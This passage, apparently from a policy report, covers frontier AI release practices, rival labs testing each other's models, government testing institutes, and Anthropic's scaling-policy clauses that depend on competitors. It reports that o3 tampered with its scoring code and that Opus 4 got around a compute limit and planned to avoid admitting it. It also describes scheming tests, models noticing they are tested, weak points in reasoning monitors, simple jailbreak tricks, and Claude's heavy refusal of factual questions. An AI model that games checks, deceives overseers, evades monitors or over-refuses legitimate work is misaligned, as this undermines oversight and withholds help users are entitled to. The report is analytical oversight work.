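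This is the most lasting result of the Seoul commitments, and probably of all the voluntary promises up to that point. It also shows that the promises were not enough. Eight of the twenty companies missed a deadline they had publicly agreed to and faced no penalty, and the number of published frameworks did not rise between March and December 2025. The commitments were still useful, even if they last only until legislatures can replace them, but they have not shown that companies can make one another keep their promises.

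The promise to stop was weakened more than the promise to publish when the commitments were written into law. The EU code keeps a version of the promise to stop by letting signatories proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. California requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but does not require it to promise that it will ever hold a model back.

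California enforces whatever a company chooses to promise in its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a frontier developer, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose that one fictional company, Alder, promises not to release any model that can break into hospital networks, while another, Birch, says only that it "may consider" a delay. If both release such a model, Alder has clearly violated its framework and Birch probably hasn't. Alder's lawyers would then have good reason to recommend Birch's wording for the next version.

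## Releases under competition, 2023 to 2025

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum time for testing a model or a deadline for publishing its system card. To release before a rival, a company could shorten testing and delay the system card without clearly breaking a promise. In 2024 and 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of doing so.

### Ten releases and their system cards

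The table lists five releases whose safety document came late or never, and five whose document came out the same day. The last column gives the nearest notable release by another of the five leading American developers.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Days between | Nearest rival release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | 0 | Claude (Anthropic), same day |
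| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google), 1 day later |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | January 31, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google), 5 days later |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google), 3 days later |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), 3 days earlier |
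| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | ChatGPT's image mode (OpenAI), same day |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | – | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), 3 days later |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), 1 day later |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), 8 days later |
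| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 | Grok 4.1 (xAI), 1 day earlier |

Every model in the table was released within eight days of a rival model. The average gap is two days for the models whose documents were on time and three days for the others, so the models with late documents were not closer to rival releases on average. Ten releases are too few to show much, especially since half were included because people complained about them. By 2025 these companies also released models so often that almost any date was close to a rival's launch, so timing alone is poor evidence that one release caused another. Statements from inside a company about why it hurried are better evidence, and OpenAI is the only developer here with any on record.

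### Testing time from GPT-4 to o3

Critics usually measure later releases against GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI said it took this long partly because it was concerned that "racing dynamics" would lower safety standards. It also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI launched the model without the further delay.

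OpenAI spent part of those six months training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, so it was not testing a finished product throughout. It ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, 2023, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The center never had the final version, and it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a task, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Microsoft had built GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot five weeks before OpenAI published anything about the model's safety, so some of the public was already using it.

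In a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, which the Sun Journal carried in full, a member of OpenAI's team that tests for catastrophic risks confirmed that GPT-4o was tested in a single week. The team member said that this was enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had lined up human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model arrived. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

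The fallback is a better answer than the company's statement that it "didn't cut corners", because with it a bad test result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between a dangerous launch and a cancelled one. But the fallback would have worked only if the tests found the danger, and rushed tests are more likely to miss it. The team also had to warn the internal safety advisory group that the group would have little time to study the results.

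Outside red-teamers kept testing GPT-4o until late June 2024, six weeks after its launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some of that testing probably covered voice features that OpenAI had not yet released, so it doesn't prove that the features OpenAI launched were not fully tested.

Whether competition caused the hurry is less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the timing looks deliberate, but the *Post*'s sources blamed the hurry on a date set by OpenAI's leaders and did not cite Google as the reason.

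OpenAI told the *Post* that it would allow more time in future. Nine months later, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarizes the complaints:

- Staff and outside groups had less time and fewer resources than before. Some had less than a week, by the account in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.
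- OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, only on older and weaker models.
- Some tests used checkpoints, which are versions saved while a model is still in development, instead of the version that customers would get.

Here the sources did blame competition. They told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

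OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Automation could reasonably explain part of the reduction, because a computer can ask a new model thousands of known questions in an afternoon. It helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for. One person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the tests, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. The reply about checkpoints is plausible, and OpenAI had also done much of GPT-4's testing on earlier versions. On fine-tuning, the company conceded most of the complaint, answering only that no standard requires it and that it documents what it does.

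OpenAI's system card for o3 gives a milder picture than the leak. METR evaluated o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, and government institutes in the United States and Britain also had early access. Outside testers received final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, which is more than the Alignment Research Center had for GPT-4. METR still found that, in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, the model tampered with the code that scored its work.

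So a short test can find a real problem, and the long test in 2023 had large gaps. METR was still unhappy with how little time it had, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported, and thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores. For GPT-4.5 in February 2025, METR had received an earlier checkpoint only one week before release.

The *Financial Times* relied partly on unnamed testers, and testers who are satisfied with their employer's process seldom contact reporters. OpenAI's own account is selective in the company's favor. The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger because OpenAI's representative confirmed the central fact. It is fairly clear that outside testers had much less time with o3 than with GPT-4. It is harder to say whether the tests were worse, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare what each set of tests missed.

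### Late and missing documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's most capable model at release and, by many accounts, the best in the world. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the announcement did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that on April 2 Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

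Two weeks later Google published a six-page card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, and that a detailed report would follow once the whole model family was generally available. In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) describes this as Google's standing policy of writing technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage.

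A label such as "preview" is a weak defence because it describes the company's plans for a model, while the risk depends on who can use it. Google was already offering this model widely to American college students. Google has a better case on the narrower question of whether it broke its word. The commitments set no deadline, so a report 22 days after the launch was late but not clearly a breach.

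Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model. He also allowed that Google might have finished them and now be withholding results until full release. The model card's lateness was consistent with both explanations, and its contents didn't resolve the question because they omitted key results, such as those from attempts to elicit instructions for biological weapons.

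In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The version updated on May 9 no longer had that sentence in its introduction. Google's practice improved later in the year, and the Gemini 3 Pro card on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page is dated the day the model was released. By then EU law applied to such models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the criticism alone.

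OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. Its spokesperson said the model "is not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks, and the company released two of them, o3 and o4-mini, with a full system card two days after GPT-4.1.

This is the strongest reply in these cases. If o3 is stronger than GPT-4.1 at nearly everything, and tests found o3 below OpenAI's danger thresholds, then GPT-4.1 is probably below them too. The White House commitments also exempted models no stronger than the frontier. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, and as Kahn and Nolan point out, outsiders had no test results to help them judge how much its risks had grown. The argument also lets the company decide which of its models count as frontier models, so a developer that released a series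 of small improvements could go a long time without reporting on any of them.

xAI's case is the simplest. Elon Musk unveiled Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025, with a livestream about its benchmark scores. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no system card eight days later. xAI said that it had run its own evaluations. When Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism.

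Hendrycks may well have been right that tests took place, but saying so is not much use without the results. An anonymous user who tried Grok 4 concluded that it had no meaningful safeguards. In Seoul, xAI had promised to be open about how it tests its models. Its model card for Grok 4 is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch.

Marks works for a competitor, so the complaint deserves some caution. It is also the kind of sanction one would expect from the small-group argument, since a handful of companies whose researchers read one another's papers can easily shame a member that skips a common practice. It is unclear whether the complaint worked here, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models also took effect between the launch and the card's publication.

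### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 online and added, "we will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*). This was an unusually open acknowledgment that a rival's model would change a company's release schedule.

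The next model OpenAI released was o3-mini, on January 31, and R1 can have moved that date by a few days at most. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* notes that OpenAI had announced in December that the model could arrive by the end of January, after outside researchers had tested it. On January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman thanked those researchers and said that the final version would be out in a couple of weeks.

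Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is a better candidate for a release that R1 may have sped up. OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card 23 days later, when it opened the tool to ordinary subscribers. The company may therefore have regarded the first stage as a limited trial, much as Google did with its preview. OpenAI has not published its earlier schedule for Deep Research, so the link to R1 is a guess.

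A company can bring a release forward without testing it less. It might launch with fewer features or assign more people to the work. Altman's post is good evidence that competition affects timing, but it doesn't mention safety tests.

Pastor reports in *Sam Altman Says He Was Wrong About Open Source* that Altman also conceded, after the release of o3-mini, that OpenAI had lost some of its lead. In April the company revised its safety framework to allow adjustments if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

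### Models that developers held back

Developers also delayed or withheld models for stated safety reasons before 2026. Among today's leading developers, Anthropic was the first to do so. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

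Anthropic probably made a large sacrifice by holding Claude back in 2022, since it gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before OpenAI. Outsiders cannot know whether Claude was ready to sell then, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Anthropic also held back only until rivals caught up. It said it waited largely because of the effect a release would have on the race among AI developers, and that reason weakened once OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

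OpenAI's six-month delay in releasing GPT-4 had a similar weakness. OpenAI held the model back partly to avoid speeding up the race, but in November 2022, during the delay, it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. ChatGPT very likely did more to start the race than the delay did to slow it.

In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but declined to release it widely because it could be used for fraud and impersonation. Constantin suggests that no leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's abilities before Astra in 2026. Voice Engine is an exception, although it was a specialised tool and not OpenAI's main product.

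OpenAI also held back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features at the May 2024 launch, telling the *Post* that it needed to continue its safety work on them. In June it postponed the new voice mode by a month, citing both safety work to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and a need for more computing capacity.

The clearest delay of a whole model came in July 2025. OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model the following week when Altman announced that it needed more time for safety tests, since a company cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them. The model, gpt-oss, came out on August 5, about three weeks late. In the meantime, OpenAI's researchers trained versions of it to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the company's High threshold. According to the *Financial Times*,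 OpenAI had neglected this kind of fine-tuning test on its newer models.

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI may therefore have welcomed extra time to make sure its own model compared well, though nothing it published suggests it used the three weeks for that.

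## Safety tests that developers shared, 2024 to 2026

Critics of late or missing system cards usually had to rely on the developer's own account of its testing. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers. No law required it, and each company risked having a rival publish unflattering results about its products.

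### Models and access

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because the model didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's testing software handled best. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models can reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI left this feature on for most tests.

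OpenAI accessed Claude through Anthropic's public API, the interface that paying software developers use, so it could send the models questions and read the replies but couldn't inspect their parameters. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, because a filter that blocks a dangerous request, for example, would hide how the model would have responded. The tested models therefore had weaker safeguards than the ones ordinary customers used.

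Both companies put the models in contrived and difficult situations to see what they would attempt. Neither was trying to estimate how often the models misbehave in daily use.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI ran its usual internal tests on Claude with few changes and compared the results with those of its own four models.

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | A user tries to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
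| Conflicting instructions | Over several turns, a user coaxes the model to break rules set in its hidden instructions | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Tutoring | The model must guide a student without giving the answer, while the user argues for the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 (with reasoning off) did very well; Opus 4 was far behind Sonnet 4 |
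| Facts from memory | Questions about people and obscure facts, with no web search | Claude refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times, that tempt the model to cheat and then lie about it | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

Some very simple tricks worked. When a user asked how restaurant owners had fooled health inspectors "in the past", o4-mini gave detailed advice, though the trick failed on the other reasoning models. In the tutoring test, the most effective prompt came from a user who calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, and it worked on all but one of the models.

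Claude's many refusals seem to reflect caution more than knowledge. On a set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the Claude models made fewer errors mainly because they answered less often. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and got a quarter of the rest right, while Opus 4 declined 62% and got half of the rest right. OpenAI noted that such questions are almost trivial for current models with web search, which makes this weakness less important in practice.

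The scheming tasks, which OpenAI designed with the evaluation group Apollo Research, come closer to the dangers that worry safety researchers. In one, a supervisor gives the model access to a powerful tool only if it promises not to use the tool, and the model then finds that breaking the promise would get a much better result. The two companies' models barely differed overall. But some of the models recognized that they were being tested, which may have improved their behavior.

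### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic focused on long simulated conversations, many of them high-stakes. Its most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would cooperate with people who wanted to do harm. According to VentureBeat, the models gave detailed instructions for making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than Anthropic had expected.

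Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but the other three OpenAI models "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". Models from both companies flattered users to a worrying degree (sycophancy) and sometimes endorsed a simulated user's harmful decisions. Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage in the SHADE-Arena tests, although success there probably reflects skill as well as inclination. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

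Each company published results in which the other's models beat its own, so it is unlikely that either rigged its tests to embarrass a competitor.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which it said was much less prone to flattery, factual errors and cooperation with misuse. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI credited part of the improvement to its own new training technique. It also wrote that Anthropic's findings "generally align with our own active research priorities". OpenAI would probably have made these improvements without the testing.

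OpenAI promised more work on sycophancy and more published research on deception. It suggested standard testing tools to make further exchanges easier, and it recommended that Anthropic look at how often Claude refuses factual questions. Anthropic later built Petri, a project listed on its *Alignment Science Blog* that would help with the tools. Petri is an open-source program in which AI agents build test scenarios for other models, so one developer can test another's public models without negotiating anything. Anthropic may well have built it even without the exercise.

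By the time the findings appeared, OpenAI could also present its worst results as coming from an older generation of models, so publication was less damaging than it would have been in June.

### Weaknesses of the design

All six models were already on sale, so no result could have stopped their release. The exercise measured what the models were inclined to do rather than how capable they were, so it couldn't show that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

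Each company chose its own tests, and OpenAI had built many of its tests around weaknesses in its own models. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that worked on particular OpenAI models. OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude, which gave Claude an advantage. Claude may have quite different weaknesses that none of those prompts would reveal. OpenAI also developed nearly all of the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models, so the companies' tied results are hard to interpret.

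Unfamiliarity with a rival's model can distort the results in the other direction, making the model look less safe. OpenAI mostly tested Claude with reasoning on, but Opus 4 schemed less with reasoning off. The program that graded the jailbreak test also made more mistakes with Claude. In one example, a landlord who despised certain tenants asked what to say to applicants to stay within anti-discrimination law. The program passed Sonnet 4, which refused to advise on discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which gave lawful criteria to apply equally to every applicant. After checking many such cases by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's slightly lower score on that test.

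The main comparison also put OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage. They accept a separate message from the software developer who builds on them, but OpenAI left it out because Claude had no equivalent. With that message included, o3 scored above 0.98 in the tutoring test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75.

OpenAI disclosed all these problems and warned against sweeping conclusions. The scores are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. The individual failures are more useful, because a developer can reproduce a failure and try to fix it even if the comparison was unfair. Anthropic argued that no single team could think of every useful scenario, which seems to be the best reason for rivals to test each other's models.

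### The dispute over API access

On August 1, 2025, between the tests and their publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry.

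Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the dispute didn't end cross-evaluation in principle. But testing a rival's model reveals its strengths as well as its dangers, and the model's owner can't easily tell which the tester wanted to learn about. OpenAI needed Anthropic's permission to keep testing, and Anthropic could withdraw that permission at any time.

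### The second agreement that failed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to signing a contract that would have made their access to each other's models more secure. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks that September. A summary of the story on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement under which each would search the other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would get API access to the other's released models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

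AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* gives July 16 as the date Hugging Face announced that it had detected the attack later traced to OpenAI's models. The talks between OpenAI and Anthropic began before then, so that incident didn't prompt them. Relying on a podcast's account of the reporting, Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

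The obstacles Ehsan suggests include the risks that testing could expose trade secrets and let a rival distill the model. Both risks are real with an unreleased model, but the proposed deal covered only models that anyone could already pay to use. A promise to keep no data would have further reduced the risk of distillation.

Legal liability is a more convincing obstacle. Suppose Birch tests one of Alder's models and warns in writing that it can break into hospital networks, but Alder disagrees and keeps selling it. If someone then uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can use the warning as evidence that Alder knew of the danger. Elon Musk said that a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability. That would give a rival's findings legal weight they lacked in 2025, which is good for safety, but it also gives Alder's lawyers a reason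 to advise against the test. Still, the companies had accepted some of this risk by publishing their findings in 2025, so liability may not be why the deal ended.

Two companies that had already completed one exchange couldn't agree on regular tests of released products. This counts against the small-group argument, because it's hard to imagine a smaller group or a much easier subject for an agreement. No second exchange, between these two or with a third developer, appears to have followed by late 2026. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but that isn't evidence of new cross-evaluations.

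In July 2026, xAI founder Elon Musk proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk suggested starting with a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

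Review before release would fix the largest flaw in the 2025 exercise, because the developer could still hold the model back. But the reviewers would also learn how strong a competitor's next model was and roughly when to expect it, which could speed up a close race.

### Government institutes as common testers

Developers can all show their models to the same outside organization instead of to each other. The main candidates have been the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names when they began this work in 2024.

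The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5, 2024. According to NIST, the agency that houses the US institute, engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes had access to the model for a limited period. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. They had also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Both institutes also had early access to OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

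OpenAI could therefore have acted on the findings about o1 before releasing the model, which it could not do in the exchange with Anthropic. The institutes don't sell a competing chatbot, so a developer has less reason to fear that they will copy its work. They can also call on government experts in weapons and cyberattacks who may have knowledge that no company has.

Using a common tester also requires fewer agreements. To test one another, the five leading American developers would need ten two-way agreements, each with its own lawyers and disputes over access. If they all used one institute, they would need only five. Adding a sixth developer would require five more agreements without a common tester, but only one more with it.

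In light of the race models, testing by an institute also has the advantage that it could give companies some assurance with less of the information that might speed up their race. If an institute tests both Alder's and Birch's unreleased models, it could in principle confirm that neither has crossed an agreed limit, without telling either company how strong the other's model is. This would require an agreement on what the institute may reveal, which the o1 test did not include.

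The institutes' testing in 2024 and 2025 was closer to separate arrangements between companies and governments than to coordination among rivals. OpenAI's access agreement didn't depend on Anthropic's, and neither company needed to know what the institutes had found in the other's model. The institutes had no power to block a release. A developer could also stay silent about whether it had taken part, as Google did when reporters asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

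A rival's testers have daily experience of training frontier models and of how such models go wrong, which institutes may lack. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and what OpenAI called "bizarre behavior", areas outside the usual priorities of OpenAI's own testers. OpenAI seemed to see testing by rivals and testing by institutes as complementary. In its account of the exercise, it said independent evaluators such as the two institutes would be particularly valuable for standardising tests.

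Private evaluators can also test models for several developers, and some 2026 proposals would place them inside the companies. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with such groups, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work has some reason not to offend that developer.

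### Joint papers

Joint research requires less cooperation between rival developers than shared testing does. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper about the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive before the model carries it out. The researchers warned that this opportunity could be lost, because further training could teach a model to write reasoning that no longer reflects what it is doing, and new designs might not reason in words at all. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of this reasoning.

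OpenAI tested Claude the same summer and found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so plainly in its reasoning, but Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even when it went on to deceive. In one task, Opus 4 got around a limit on its computing budget and, when confronted, planned an explanation that would avoid "directly admitting" what it had done. A monitor looking for an open statement of intent would probably catch o3 more often.

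The paper is the kind of shared good that Olson's theory expects a small group to provide fairly easily. But the authors signed as researchers and didn't commit their employers to anything. Suppose Alder discovers a training method that makes its models much cheaper to run but their reasoning unreadable. If Alder gives up the method and Birch adopts it, Birch can undercut Alder's prices. To keep reasoning readable, the companies would then need an agreement to forgo the method and a way to check each other's training, and the paper provides neither.

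## Clauses that tie one developer's safeguards to its rivals, 2023 to 2026

A developer willing to hold back only if its rivals do can write that condition into its own safety policy without negotiating with anyone. Anthropic has had such a competitor-contingent clause since 2023 and OpenAI since 2025. Some clauses allow a company to lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Others require it to match a rival's better safeguards, or to wait while it is ahead. To apply these clauses, the company has to find out what its rivals are doing.

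### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

The policy had one exception, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would have been very unlikely to qualify.

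Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The policy's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but the wider exception isn't among them. Many people still believed the promise to pause was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

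The promise did affect what Anthropic built. In a post explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard, which it began applying in May 2025.

That same month, Anthropic also made ASL-3 easier to meet. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is plausible, but the change shows a weakness in any promise to pause until safeguards meet a standard, because the company can rewrite the standard instead of improving its safeguards.

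### What version 3.0 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

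Some of those recommendations had been Anthropic's own commitments. One is security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, roughly Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. Another is to make a case that the developer has reduced the risks from models that automate AI research to an acceptable level. The old policy required Anthropic to make this case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy only recommends it, and only at a much higher level of ability.

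Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, didn't lower any already in place. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The two approaches could lead to much the same result if Anthropic knew everything about its rivals. But if it couldn't tell how careful they were, it would have kept its strong safeguards under the old policy, whereas it has no duty to adopt them under the new one.

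### Three scenarios in version 3.4

The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The policy's clauses about rivals are in an appendix.

| Scenario | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
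| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that competitor | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything |

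The first two scenarios apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles, so that two years' normal progress happens in one, and automated research is a plausible main cause. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in that time.

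In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concedes that this has been hard to define.

Anthropic's duty to wait is harder to trigger than to end. It begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but Anthropic can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant.

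The scenarios also leave a large gap. Suppose that Alder, a fictional company with Anthropic's policy, is about to finish a highly capable model. Its rivals Birch and Cedar are both two months behind. Birch publishes thorough safety reports, but Cedar publishes almost nothing. Alder isn't clearly ahead, and it can't show that all its competitors are careful, so neither duty to delay applies. Alder would still have to keep its existing protections and report on the model's risks. In a close race, at least one developer is likely to publish as little as Cedar.

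Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Since version 3.1 (April 2026), the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances. The company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but the decision is entirely its own.

### OpenAI's four conditions

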